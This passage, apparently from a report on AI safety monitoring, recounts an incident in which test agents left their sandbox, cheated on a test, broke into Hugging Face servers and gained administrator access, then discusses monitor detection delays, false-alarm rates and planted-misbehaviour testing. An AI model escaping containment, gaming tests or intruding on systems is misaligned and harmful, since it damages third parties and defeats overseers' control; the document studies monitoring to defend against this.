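The alert of 19 July came 11 days after the agents reached the internet and eight days after they began breaking into Hugging Face. It concerned activity inside OpenAI, so it did not directly reveal the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents.

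The agents moved much faster than the response. METR's investigation found that within four hours they had developed a general way to cheat on the test. Once they could run commands on Hugging Face's servers, they took less than 13 hours to gain administrator access to several groups of machines. A check every 30 minutes would have had about 26 chances to raise an alarm in that time.

Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour during these tests. OpenAI later replayed the agents' recorded behaviour through its expanded monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they had broken into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI expanded the system in response to this incident, so the replay is weak evidence of how quickly it would detect an unfamiliar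 one.

An earlier alert might not have been enough either. OpenAI received an alert within about a day of the first takeover of the package server, but the staff on duty decided that the test did not need to stop. Earlier, in late May, an internal team had seen an agent use a message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. The incident response leads did not grasp the message board's significance at the time. These cases suggest that, for attacks that take hours or days, developers would gain more from monitoring every workload and agreeing in advance when to stop one than from making an existing monitor a few minutes faster.

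### Figures that developers don't publish

Developers publish few of the figures needed to judge whether these monitors could safely run faster. OpenAI gives time limits for its reviews and halts, but these do not measure detection delay. For the monitor that follows long runs, it gives neither a false-alarm rate nor the average time between the start of misbehaviour and a pause. CIOL notes that OpenAI has also not disclosed how often Control Room stops jobs or how many of those stops follow false alerts.

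Anthropic publishes more about its classifiers' errors than about their delay. The classifiers had a refusal rate of 0.05% over a month-long trial. The false alarm rate was at most that high, because some of the refused requests may have been harmful. To measure the delay, an outsider would need to know the token at which each harmful passage began and the token at which the classifier stopped it.

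Developers could measure a monitor's miss rate and detection delay by planting misbehaviour at known times in realistic work. OpenAI says targeted tests like these are the way to find out how much its monitor misses. If a monitor caught all of 300 varied, independent planted cases, the rule of three would put its miss rate on such cases below about 1%. The same cases would also provide a distribution of detection delays.
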